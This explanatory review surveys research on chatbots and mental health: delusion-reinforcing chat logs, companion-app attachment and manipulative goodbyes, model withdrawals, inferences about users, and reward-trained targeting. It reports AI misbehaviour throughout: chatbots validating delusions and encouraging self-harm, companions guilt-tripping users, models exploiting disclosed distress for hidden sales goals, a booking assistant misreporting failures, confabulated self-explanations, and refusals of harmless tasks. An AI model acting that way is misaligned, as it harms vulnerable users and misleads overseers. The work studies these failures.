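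In another case, the psychosis clearly came before the chatbot use. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man who believed he was receiving coded messages about a mission. He was already taking medication for psychosis, with limited improvement, when he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot.

The order of events is less clear in the case of a 13-year-old girl described in *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026). Her parents found thousands of messages she had sent to a chatbot, beginning three months before she went to hospital. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur, but she also had a slight fever, was confused and had not slept for a week, so doctors investigated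 physical causes as well.

In cases like these, doctors can sometimes read the messages and confirm that a chatbot endorsed a patient's delusion, but they can't establish whether the patient would have stayed well, or recovered sooner, without the chatbot. Doctors are also more likely to write up a striking case than an ordinary one, so the number of reports doesn't show how common the problem is.

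### What the chat logs contain

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied such conversations on a larger scale. They collected 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. One had died by suicide. The researchers listed 28 features, such as signs of delusional thinking, and had a language model check every message for them.

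Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. Nine of the 19 people had developed pseudoscientific theories, for example about travelling faster than light, and AI sentience was a major theme in nine logs. The chatbots encouraged these ideas, attributing grand importance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages and claiming or implying that they were sentient in 21.2%.

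Moore and colleagues report in one place that over 70% of chatbot messages show signs of sycophancy, and in another that over 80% do. Both figures overstate how often chatbots flatter users, because they include messages that only summarize what the user has said. Therapists also summarize what their clients say, to show that they have understood.

Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. The researchers say that romance may keep people talking, or that people settling in for a long conversation may be more likely to turn romantic.

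The chatbots responded unreliably when someone was in danger. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm (69 messages), the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56% of the time, but encouraged or assisted it about 10% of the time. When users wrote about violence towards others (82 messages), the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. Even one such reply is a serious failure, though these numbers are small and come from a few people.

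Reading the messages by hand also showed that automated detection can be unreliable. Two of the researchers reviewed every message that the language model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal, but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. Anthropic's and OpenAI's estimates depend on similar software, and nobody could check millions of conversations by hand.

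The logs can show how chatbots behave once someone has become deluded, but we can't use them to estimate how often people become deluded, because the researchers looked for people who had been harmed and excluded logs without signs of delusions. They also had no comparison group. If chatbots tell contented heavy users just as often that their ideas will change the world, such praise may not be what distinguishes the people who became deluded.

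### What health records add

Health records avoid one weakness of the chat logs, because the patients in them didn't volunteer for a study of chatbot harm. Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness, according to Fortune (2026). They looked for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including misspellings, and found them in 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of these patients, PsyPost reports. The most common problem was worsening delusions, in 11 cases.

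Thirty-eight patients is about 1 in 1,400 of those whose records the researchers searched. The true number could be much higher, since staff can only record chatbot use they know about. But some of the 38 might have got worse without a chatbot, and the researchers didn't compare them with similar patients who never used one. Notes about possible harm became more frequent over time, which could reflect more harm, more chatbot use or more doctors asking about it.

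Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, argues in Aarhus University's *New research* that "we now know enough" to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That is reasonable as advice to be careful, since a doctor can easily ask a patient about chatbots without proof of causation. However, the study doesn't show how large the risk is.

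### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Researchers disagree about what to call these cases. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) use the popular label "AI psychosis" for cases in which intensive chatbot use accompanies delusional thinking. They propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities combine with the chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. The literature review *The Parallel Consultation* accepts "AI-associated psychosis" as a description but not as an established diagnosis, and says the evidence cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

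Moore and colleagues prefer the term "AI delusions" because delusions are a symptom, while psychosis is a broader condition that can also involve hallucinations and disorganized thought. They had no diagnoses for their participants, so the narrower term fits their evidence better. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) focus more on the user's habit and suggest treating heavy chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction that can interact with a vulnerability to psychosis.

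The choice of words could affect treatment. If doctors had described the man in London as having "AI psychosis", they might have paid too little attention to the drugs, but if they had ignored the chatbot, they might have sent him home to a program that contradicted their advice. "Delusions that a chatbot reinforced" is clumsier, but it describes what the messages can show and leaves the cause open.

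## How does product design deepen attachment, and what happens when the product changes?

Loneliness or illness can make a person more likely to become attached to a chatbot, but the developer decides what the chatbot remembers, whether it claims to have feelings and how it reacts when the user wants to leave. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes in detail how such choices affected 16 people who had started a romantic relationship with a chatbot as young adults. All 16 were interviewed, and 13 also shared parts of their chats. Only six had ended the relationship. Some used companion apps and others used general assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude. The interviews can show how a feature affects someone, but not how often, because the sample was small and some participants had already posted publicly about their companions.

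### The features that build attachment

Memory across sessions saves people from repeatedly explaining a problem such as a divorce, and it makes advice more relevant. It also makes a chatbot seem to care. One woman said that she grew fonder of her Replika as it learned more about her, until it "became more than a tool". Another took her companion's mention of a small detail from days earlier as a sign that he cared about her. That inference is sensible between people, who tend to remember what matters to them, but an app can store every detail. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, want regulators to cap memory across sessions in emotionally supportive conversations. A cap would probably weaken attachment, but someone with a long illness would have to keep explaining it.

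A constant persona gives the chatbot the same name, manner and life story in every conversation. One autistic man's companion had a persona that was also autistic and complained about its family, which made him feel understood, and he thought the app was worth the $40 he paid. He tried to leave the app but went back because the animated characters seemed so alive. We can't tell from this whether he was dependent on the app or had decided that it helped him.

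The evidence is stronger that claims to have feelings or needs deepen attachment. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people became more attached to models that claimed feelings and confided in users, though those models were also warmer in other ways. Being needed can be pleasant and makes a conversation feel less one-sided, but it can also become a burden. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study told her companion every morning that she loved him, and the chatbot kept asking whether she meant it. When a man told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved.

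Some companions also send messages without being asked, which a person who lives alone may welcome. But when one woman visited her human boyfriend's city, her companion sent notifications asking why she was with someone else and claiming that it "could be better". Another woman suspected that her app's messages were partly meant to keep her chatting, yet still felt that her companion needed company. These are only two accounts, and neither shows that the messages made anyone dependent.

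Pricing affects which of these features a company has reason to build. A company that sells extra messages earns more when people write more. One woman's companion would get angry and block her, and she used up her free daily messages winning him back, then had to pay to continue. With a flat monthly fee, each reply costs the company money, so the most profitable subscriber may be someone who stays for years but writes little. Both kinds of company benefit from attachment, but only the first benefits directly from long conversations. Free messages also let people try a companion before paying, and heavy users may subsidize everyone else.

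### What companion apps say when users leave

The best evidence that companion apps try to keep people talking comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp, 2025). The researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the app's reply. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people coded each reply for six kinds of manipulation, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, making the user feel guilty, or describing the character physically holding the user back.

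The coders found manipulation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. They found none in the replies from Flourish, a wellness app. The paper's overall figure of 37.4% excludes Flourish and would fall to 31% with it included. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them, but a single wellness app can't establish why the other apps didn't do the same.

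These percentages apply only to replies to users who say goodbye, and many people simply close the app. In a preliminary study of three apps, nearly a quarter of users sent a farewell message before leaving.

De Freitas and colleagues tested how manipulative replies to a goodbye affect users by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion they had built for the study. Participants then said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, after which they could leave or carry on for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read the same manipulative replies, or a neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that replied that way.

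| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at something more to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

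All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline claim that they raised engagement "by up to 14x" is true only of the number of messages, which started close to zero. The most effective reply, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", kept people for an extra 82 seconds on average, though most people would also wait if a human said it.

People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. In the researchers' analysis, anger seemed to make people write more after all five manipulative replies, though it didn't keep them longer, and curiosity helped to explain why the hint worked so well. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after the manipulative reply, three-quarters of the participants said again that they were leaving. Many were polite, and one offered to come back after eight in the evening.

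The reply that appealed to curiosity worked best, and people minded it least. Those who read it were no more likely to want to quit than those who read the neutral reply, whereas clinging or grabbing put many readers off. A company that watched only for complaints and cancellations would therefore tend to remove the crude tactics and keep the most effective one. Harvard's summary of the study reports that curiosity had less effect on people who noticed the attempt to manipulate them, so users have some defence.

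None of this shows that manipulative farewells make people dependent. The participants were paid to talk to a chatbot that was new to them, and the researchers measured extra use within a single session. A further experiment found that the hint worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on a bond with the chatbot. Guilt had no detectable effect on these new users, but it might on someone who has talked to the same character for a year.

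Chen and Hiniker's interviews suggest that a companion's responses can make it harder for users to leave. One woman had decided to delete Replika after her exams, but her companion's farewell made her wonder whether she should. Another wanted to leave a possessive character on Character.AI, and it threatened to kill itself. This frightened her, and she has been wary of AI relationships since.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions "are designed to hold onto their users". They call such features relationship-based deceptive patterns, which exploit people's urge to build and tend relationships to benefit the product. The chats don't show what the companies intended. A user had based the possessive character on someone in a novel who had a mental illness, so the model may have been playing that part. That wouldn't excuse the company, which could prevent threats of suicide no matter who created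 the characters.

### When does reliance become a problem?

Many people become attached to AI without encountering a manipulative farewell. Shi and colleagues argue that emotional support from AI often begins by accident, when someone asks for help with a tense email and ends up complaining about a colleague. If the reply is comforting, they expect more from AI next time and are more likely to turn to it. The researchers call this path dependence, because earlier choices make some later ones more likely. They think people are drawn more strongly to AI than to a human confidant because it is always available and never tired.

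Their main evidence comes from the four-week MIT and OpenAI trial. Before and after it, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned to personal conversations, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Preferences hardly changed among those assigned to impersonal topics. Because topics were assigned at random, the conversations themselves probably caused the difference.

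But people can change their preferences without changing how they live. In the same trial, Fang and colleagues found that the assigned conditions did not significantly affect emotional dependence or time spent with other people. Some participants may have learned that ChatGPT was better at these conversations than they had expected. The change in preference would matter more if they later stopped confiding in friends, since confiding helps friendships grow.

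*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines emotional reliance as turning to an AI for support and help with one's feelings. The paper doesn't consider this a problem in itself, but calls it overreliance when it becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or when it reduces a person's autonomy. Harm is a separate question, because someone can rely heavily on a chatbot and be fine, or be hurt by one they barely use.

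The researchers applied these definitions to 114 conversations that 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI had donated, after removing those that were purely role play. They looked for 14 behaviours linked to overreliance and found at least one in 63.2% of the conversations, but saw harm in only 10.5%.

The 63.2% figure greatly overstates how common overreliance is. The most frequent behaviour was sharing one's private life, and the most widespread was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion. Both are normal uses of a companion app, and neither meets the researchers' own definition of overreliance. Behaviours closer to that definition were rare. Users claimed an exclusive bond in five conversations, said they had no need to talk to others in five, and returned compulsively in one. Five conversations contained about 61% of the messages that showed any of the 14 behaviours, which fits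 OpenAI's finding that emotional use is concentrated among a few people.

The link between overreliance and harm is also weaker than it looks. Nguyen and colleagues report that emotional dependence often occurred alongside harm, but their list of harms includes "dependency" and "attachment", so some of the overlap comes from counting the same thing twice. They also usually couldn't observe reliance developing, because half of the users with dated chats had histories spanning only a few hours. The distinction is still useful because it directs attention to whether a woman can stop, see her friends and make her own decisions, rather than to how fond she is of her chatbot.

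### When a companion changes or disappears

A person can lose a companion overnight when a company changes its product. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 disruptions from February 2023 to May 2026. Eleven were withdrawals of a service, character or model, and seven limited how much people could talk or how much of their history they could keep. Safety or legal compliance was a reason for half of the disruptions.

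An early example is Replika, which removed erotic role play in February 2023 amid regulatory and safety concerns, without telling users beforehand. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas found in an earlier study that about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion. Users could still talk to their companions after the change, but research that Do and colleagues summarize found that some felt they were talking to a different character. Some mourned, and their mental health deteriorated.

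GPT-4o was a general assistant, yet its withdrawal caused a similar reaction. OpenAI had rolled back a sycophantic update to the model in April 2025, and it removed access to the model when it released GPT-5 that August. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and some described losing a friend. Do and colleagues cite an analysis of the protest, which found that people missed both a useful tool and a companion they considered irreplaceable. They also objected to having no choice.

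To measure such reactions, Do and colleagues analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from forums about the affected products. They had enough data for 19 of the 30 disruptions. For each one, they used the previous 90 days to estimate a trend, adjusted it for changes in three unrelated forums, and checked whether distressed language departed from it over the following two weeks. In simplified form, the model is:

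expected distress on day t = baseline + trend × t + changes in other forums + jump + change in trend × t

The last two terms apply only from the day of the disruption. On average, the odds that a post contained suicidal language jumped by 11.5%, anxious language by 10.1% and stressed language by 5.8%. If 2% of posts had contained suicidal language before, the 11.5% increase would bring that to about 2.2%. The range of plausible values for the change in suicidal language just includes zero.

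The increase in suicidal language was 45.6% larger, in terms of odds, when the change removed something people used to sustain the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic conversation. Loneliness also rose more in those cases, and it rose 49.2% more when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old version. Because there were only 19 disruptions, this last estimate is very imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to more than 100%.

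These results describe forums, so they can't show that any individual became more distressed. A disruption may bring upset people to a forum while contented users stay away, which would raise the share of distressed posts even if nobody's mood changed. As in the earlier Reddit study of Replika users, the software can also misclassify a post's mood because of its vocabulary, for example when an angry user writes that a company "killed" their partner. The study probably also overstates the effect of a typical product change, because unless users lost access completely, the researchers generally included a change only if users had visibly objected.

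### The developer's dilemma

When a developer discovers that a companion is harming people, keeping it prolongs the risk, but removing it distresses users who are attached to it, including many it never harmed. The same trait can cause both the harm and the attachment, as when a model always takes the user's side. After legal and regulatory pressure over the suicide of a 14-year-old user, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in late 2025. Do and colleagues note that some users found losing access highly distressing.

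Distress at removal is a weak argument for keeping a harmful model indefinitely. Most models are replaced eventually, so delay usually postpones the distress while the harm continues. More people may also become attached during the delay. A short delay can still be worthwhile if the developer uses it to prepare people. Suppose a model contributes to 10 crises a month, and removing it without warning would cause another 40. If two months of preparation would cut the 40 to 10, the model would contribute to 20 crises during the delay, but the preparation would prevent 30. If preparation would prevent only 10, the developer should remove the model at once. Nobody knows the real numbers, and a developer shouldn't delay removal to estimate them when there is an immediate danger to life.

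Preparing users for the end of an AI interaction may help. Do and colleagues describe an experiment in which people felt less loss when they had been warned that an immersive AI interaction would end, especially if they were strongly attached. But a warning may not be enough. The companion app Soulmate gave about a week's notice before it closed, and many of the 58 users in a study of the shutdown still described it as a death. Some tried to recreate their companion on another platform. Letting users export old conversations makes that easier, which helps them if the company has merely run out of money but may defeat the purpose of ending the companion if it was encouraging someone's delusions. Continued access to the old version has the same drawback, because the people most likely to want it may also be the most at risk.

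The dilemma was less stark for GPT-4o, whose removal Do and colleagues classify as ordinary product development rather than a safety measure. A company that replaces a model for convenience has much less reason to rush and can more easily keep the old one available for a while.

### Can attachment be a reasonable choice?

Some attached users don't need protecting from their companions. Nguyen and colleagues say that attachment, intimacy and affection towards an AI can be meaningful without undermining a person's well-being or autonomy. A widower who talks to a character every evening, sees his children on Sundays and knows that the character is software has made a choice about his own life. Other people may find it sad, but adults are free to make such choices. If the company deletes the character, his grief wouldn't show that he was wrong to become attached, just as grieving for a dog wouldn't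 show that he was wrong to have one.

This argument is persuasive about attachment, but it doesn't justify every way of producing it. A man who enjoys the conversation can choose to stay, but a character that invents a crisis whenever he says goodnight interferes with that choice. In the farewell experiments, people stayed longer without enjoying it more. The argument is also weaker for children and for anyone who believes a companion's claim that it is real and loves them.

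Respect for adult choice is also a reason not to remove a companion abruptly, because a company that invites people to form a relationship and then ends it without notice isn't respecting their choice. But that respect doesn't give users a right to keep a particular model forever. The widower who relies on a companion in the evenings can choose sensibly only if the company tells him at the start that it may go bankrupt, change its model or discover that the same character is harming someone else.

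## What does a model infer about the person it is talking to?

A companion app can remember what a user has told it, and a language model also infers things the user never mentioned. If a woman asks where to get a cheap lunch near the Eiffel Tower, the model will probably give prices in euros because people pay in euros in Paris, even though she didn't name a currency. She might be annoyed if the model asked which one she meant.

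Suppose a man writes that his neighbour keeps looking at his windows, and asks how to tell whether someone has tampered with his phone. The model infers from his wording that he is paranoid. It tells him that the neighbour's behaviour is suspicious and lists more signs of surveillance to look for, because people who write like this tend to like such answers. This example is only an illustration. The chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected show chatbots reinforcing people's delusions, but they don't show that the chatbots did so because they had identified those people as paranoid.

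An inference can be true, like the one about the euros, or false, as the one about the man would be if his neighbour really had put spyware on his phone. Either kind is misused if it shapes the answer in a way that works against the user, or affects an answer that it has no bearing on. If the man is paranoid, for example, the model's inference was correct but its answer made him worse. Better guesses would reduce false inferences but could make misuse easier.

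Adapting to a user can also be harmless and barely noticeable. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) describes a word puzzle in which ChatGPT supplied words to match a speaker's definitions. ChatGPT chose American words such as "apartment" 93% of the time when researchers said the speaker was American and 91% of the time when they said the speaker was British.

### Guesses from slight cues

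Models can also infer a writer's personal traits without being told them. In 2024, GPT-3.5 guessed the gender of people on the dating site OkCupid with 86% accuracy from about 300 words of their profiles. It also did well on ethnicity and education, but for age and sexuality it did no better than guessing from how common each group was. The model was asked directly for a guess, so this early experiment can't show whether models make such guesses unprompted while helping with something else.

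In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested what three small models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B) infer about a user, using 14,000 artificial conversations. A simulated user said hello and then asked for advice six times. In some conversations, every request included something stereotypically linked to one group, such as miso soup, beer or going to the mall. In others, the user mentioned neutral things such as bread or watching movies.

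When the user then asked a direct question such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. Indirect questions produced different results for some groups. After a conversation full of stereotypically Asian interests, Llama wrote a story about the user visiting a festival of their own culture, with Korean street food and K-pop. The researchers also used probes, which read an attribute from a model's activations. The probe for Gemma classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of these conversations, compared with 7.4% of the neutral ones.

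The festival story shows a revealed belief, which is an assumption about the user that is evident in a model's answers, whether or not it is true. The request pushed Llama towards a guess because it is hard to write about "my culture" without choosing one, though Llama could have asked. The contrast with the direct questions means that a user who asks a chatbot what it thinks of them may learn very little about the assumptions behind its advice.

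Stating their gender helps users avoid being misidentified by a model, but not always. In some conversations, users stated their gender and then mentioned interests stereotypically linked to another, such as a man asking about designing clothes. Gemma's answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped gender 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points more often than after neutral conversations. According to its probe, Llama assigned these users the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

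These numbers probably overstate what happens in an ordinary chat, because few people mention six stereotypical details in a row. The stereotypes were also largely American, and the models were much smaller than those in today's popular chatbots. The study is better evidence that models can draw false conclusions from hobbies and food than of how often they do.

### Different answers to the same question

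A model could guess someone's age or ethnicity without changing its advice. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested whether these characteristics affect answers to questions where they should make no difference. They took 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people whose age, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics were on record. They added a question to the end of each conversation, such as whether to see a doctor about a symptom, and had Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answer it. The questions covered medicine, law, government benefits, politically charged facts and salaries.

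The answers differed between groups in all five areas. Llama 3 answered Black users differently from White users on a little under half of the medical questions. Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for government benefits, although the rules did not depend on gender. The models were also less likely to advise older people to see a doctor for the same symptoms, and gave them more conservative answers to political questions.

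"Differently" here means the probability of a "yes" shifted by a statistically significant amount, and with thousands of conversations even a tiny shift can be significant. In the paper's charts, most of the average differences by gender and ethnicity are around 0.1 or less in log odds, which would move a 50% chance of "yes" to at most about 52.5%. The largest average difference in recommended salary was just over $400, or about 0.7% of a $60,000 salary. For medicine and law, the researchers also chose the questions on which each model's answer was least certain and so easiest to sway. Small differences can still add up when millions of people ask, but most users would have received the same answer whichever group they belonged to.

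The results also don't establish that the models inferred anyone's identity. Some of the earlier conversations were about values or controversial subjects, so they could reveal a user's opinions as well as their age. If older users expressed more conservative views, a model that tended to agree with people would give them more conservative answers without inferring their age. Kearney and colleagues controlled for the type of conversation but not for what each person said, and they acknowledge that some users may have stated their identity outright.

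Whichever explanation is right, the advice an older woman with chest pain gets shouldn't depend on her age or her politics. But the explanation matters to a developer, who could remove all information about age from a model's activations and still find that older users got different answers.

### When users say they are vulnerable

People often tell a chatbot about their difficulties directly. The model then has to determine how this should affect its responses, and it can react too strongly or too weakly.

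Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, found that some models scored lower on harmless tasks when the request mentioned a mental health condition. The models carried out 176 tasks with tools such as web search, in both harmful and harmless versions. Some requests began with a short biography of a project coordinator who liked reading and movies, and some of these added the sentence "I have a mental health condition." On the harmless tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 59.5% with no biography, 50.7% with the ordinary one and 44.6% with the one that mentioned the condition. GPT-5.2 scored 62.3%, 55.7% and 51.9%, while GPT-5 mini's score hardly changed.

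Refusals also increased on harmless tasks, so a person who mentions their depression could get less help with something unrelated to it. But for both Opus and GPT-5.2, more than half of the drop came from the ordinary biography, so even a detail like enjoying movies may change how a model handles a request. The mental health sentence had a modest additional effect, which did not always remain statistically significant after Yildirim corrected for the number of comparisons.

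A model can also bring up an identity that has little to do with the problem. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) compares answers to 50 mental health questions when the user states no identity, says they are straight, or says they are LGBTQIA+. The answers mentioned the user's identity in 39 cases when the user was LGBTQIA+ and in two when the user was straight. Mentioning it could help someone who is afraid to come out to their parents, but if the same person can't sleep because of exams, it implies that their identity is part of a problem that may be unrelated.

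Reacting too weakly can be more dangerous than reacting too strongly. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani, et al., 2026) compared how six models responded to matched pairs of simulated conversations. In both versions, the user became increasingly distressed and finally mentioned harming themselves or someone else. In one version, the user also held a delusion, such as the belief that self-harm served a spiritual purpose. The models recognized distress about equally often in both versions, but they were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the user to help when the user held a delusion.

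Fewer than 5% of replies from GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave any support to the delusion, compared with 41% from Llama 3.3 70B and 53% to 61% from three smaller models. The failures were associated with gradually accepting the user's premises over the conversation, rather than with sympathy for the user's feelings. This suggests that a model can reinforce a delusion by going along with it, without inferring that this particular user would welcome that.

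Having a model assess the user's distress before replying was not enough to produce a safe answer, even when the assessment was correct. Assessing whether the user was delusional and adding guidance on how to respond worked better, but the most vulnerable models were unreliable at recognizing delusions. Another language model simulated the users, so the percentages may not apply to real patients. Still, the matched pairs are strong evidence that the delusion itself changed how the weaker models responded.

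### Using a disclosure against the user

In those conversations, nobody had instructed the models to harm the user. But a business that offers its customers a chatbot may have goals that conflict with theirs. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a business puts such a goal in the model's hidden instructions. In one example, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a hidden goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher instead, "considering how tight things are right now".

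The researchers repeated this kind of test with 15 models and 540 everyday decisions. For each decision, they found which of two options a model preferred, then instructed it to promote the other. Fourteen of the models followed the instruction, and 12 used the customer's distress or lack of money to support it. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of its replies.

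A model might mention money in its sales pitch whatever the customer says, so Jiang and colleagues compared customers for whom money was tight with customers for whom it was "not an issue". Among nine open models, the hidden goal increased the use of the customer's finances as a sales argument by 10.4 percentage points more when money was tight. The corresponding difference between anxious and calm customers was 6.7 points. But the models used a customer's lack of knowledge less than they used a customer's knowledge, and having nobody to talk to made no clear difference.

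This is the clearest evidence of misuse, although the customers had disclosed their situation, so the model didn't need to infer it. The experiment measured what the models wrote, not whether real customers took the voucher. Because the instructions came from the business, the experiment also can't show whether a model would learn to exploit people without being told to.

### Why approval can reward telling users apart

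Training on users' approval could teach a model to do that. Suppose that 2% of users reward a reply that validates a delusion with +1, and the other 98% punish it with −1. A reply that doesn't validate the delusion earns 0 from everyone. The model's average reward then depends on whom it validates:

| Whom the model validates | Calculation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × (−1) | −0.96 |
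| No one | 0.02 × 0 + 0.98 × 0 | 0 |
| Only the 2% | 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 | +0.02 |

A model that can tell users apart earns the most reward by validating only the people who reward it for doing so. If it can't tell them apart, it earns the most by validating no one. Training can push a model toward selective validation even if the model doesn't intend any harm.

The model can miss some of these users, but it can wrongly validate very few of the others. Suppose it recognizes 80% of the users who reward validation and wrongly validates 1% of the others. Its average reward is 0.02 × 0.8 − 0.98 × 0.01, or about +0.006. If it wrongly validates 2% of the others, the average falls to about −0.004, and it would do better to validate no one. A more accurate user model therefore makes targeting more rewarding.

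Even a gain of 0.02 can influence training, because training can change a model's answers to some messages and not others. When a message contains the cues that mark someone as one of the 2%, validating them scores a full point higher than not validating them. That difference is just as large when such users are rare, although the model has fewer examples to learn from.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). In one setting, the users told a therapy chatbot, based on the small model Llama 3 8B, that they wanted to do something harmful, such as use drugs. Another model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. The researchers trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst, then repeated the process with the new version.

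When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and still gave everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers had made these users easy to recognize by giving them backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. But the researchers report that the chatbot also learned to target these users without being told they were gullible.

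The chatbot scored about the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training, probably because the tests didn't contain the cues that triggered its harmful behaviour. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce that behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but it could also make the problem harder to see. In a separate setting, a booking assistant had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but with the filter it learned to talk customers out of booking instead.

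The experiment shows that training can produce targeting if some users reward harmful answers and the model can recognize those users. It can't show how many real users reward harmful answers, because the researchers wrote that behaviour into the simulation. Some probably do, since Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users who appeared to have adopted a false belief gave above-average ratings to the conversations involved.

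Later evidence from real users shows that models can learn cruder ways to exploit approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a model to earn "Love" reactions, and it began to overuse phrases such as "bye, sending love!" When the reactions counted heavily in training, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Repeating a popular phrase is much simpler than working out which users will reward validation, and easier to spot.

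The sycophantic GPT-4o update was easy to spot because the model flattered so many people. If it had flattered only one user in fifty, and only users who enjoyed flattery, OpenAI might have received very few complaints.

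## Can a model's picture of its user be read and changed?

When a model flatters only a few users, its activations might reveal its assumptions about them, even if its answers seem normal. Researchers can look for these assumptions by asking the model, by using a probe to read a user attribute from the activations, or by training a decoder to answer questions about the activations. They can also test whether an assumption affects the answers by changing the activations that represent it.

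Suppose a man asks a chatbot what to wear to a friend's wedding. He hasn't mentioned his gender, but he asked about skin care earlier in the chat, and the chatbot suggests a dress. It has probably inferred that he is a woman. We would like to confirm that and find out whether correcting the inference would make the chatbot suggest a suit instead.

### Asking the model

If a user asks a chatbot whether it thinks they are a man or a woman, the answer may not reveal the assumption behind its advice. Neplenbroek and colleagues found this problem when they asked small models about race.

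A model's account of its own work can also be false. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B for very large primes, such as the 9,973rd, which it could not give without help. They then gave it a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer. When they asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to make up a clever mathematical trick to explain its answer.

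More advanced models may be no more likely to disclose what they infer about their users. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by the non-profit Transluce, which found that leading models changed their behaviour according to who they inferred the user was, but rarely mentioned the inference.

### A dashboard for ordinary users

A probe doesn't depend on what the model is willing to write. A language model processes text in successive stages called layers. At each layer, Llama 3.1 8B represents each piece of text as a list of 4,096 numbers. A probe for gender multiplies each number h by a weight w, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

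P(woman) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b

Training sets the weights and the constant b so that the probe correctly predicts the user's gender in conversations where researchers already know it. Researchers can also use the weights to try to steer the model. Adding a positive multiple of them to the activations raises the probe's estimate that the user is a woman, and may also change the model's answers.

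Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, let ordinary users read and change a chatbot's picture of them. A display next to the chat window of Llama 2 Chat 13B showed probes' estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and updated as the conversation went on. Users could also change an attribute themselves, for example by setting the chatbot's confidence that they were male to 100%, and get a new answer.

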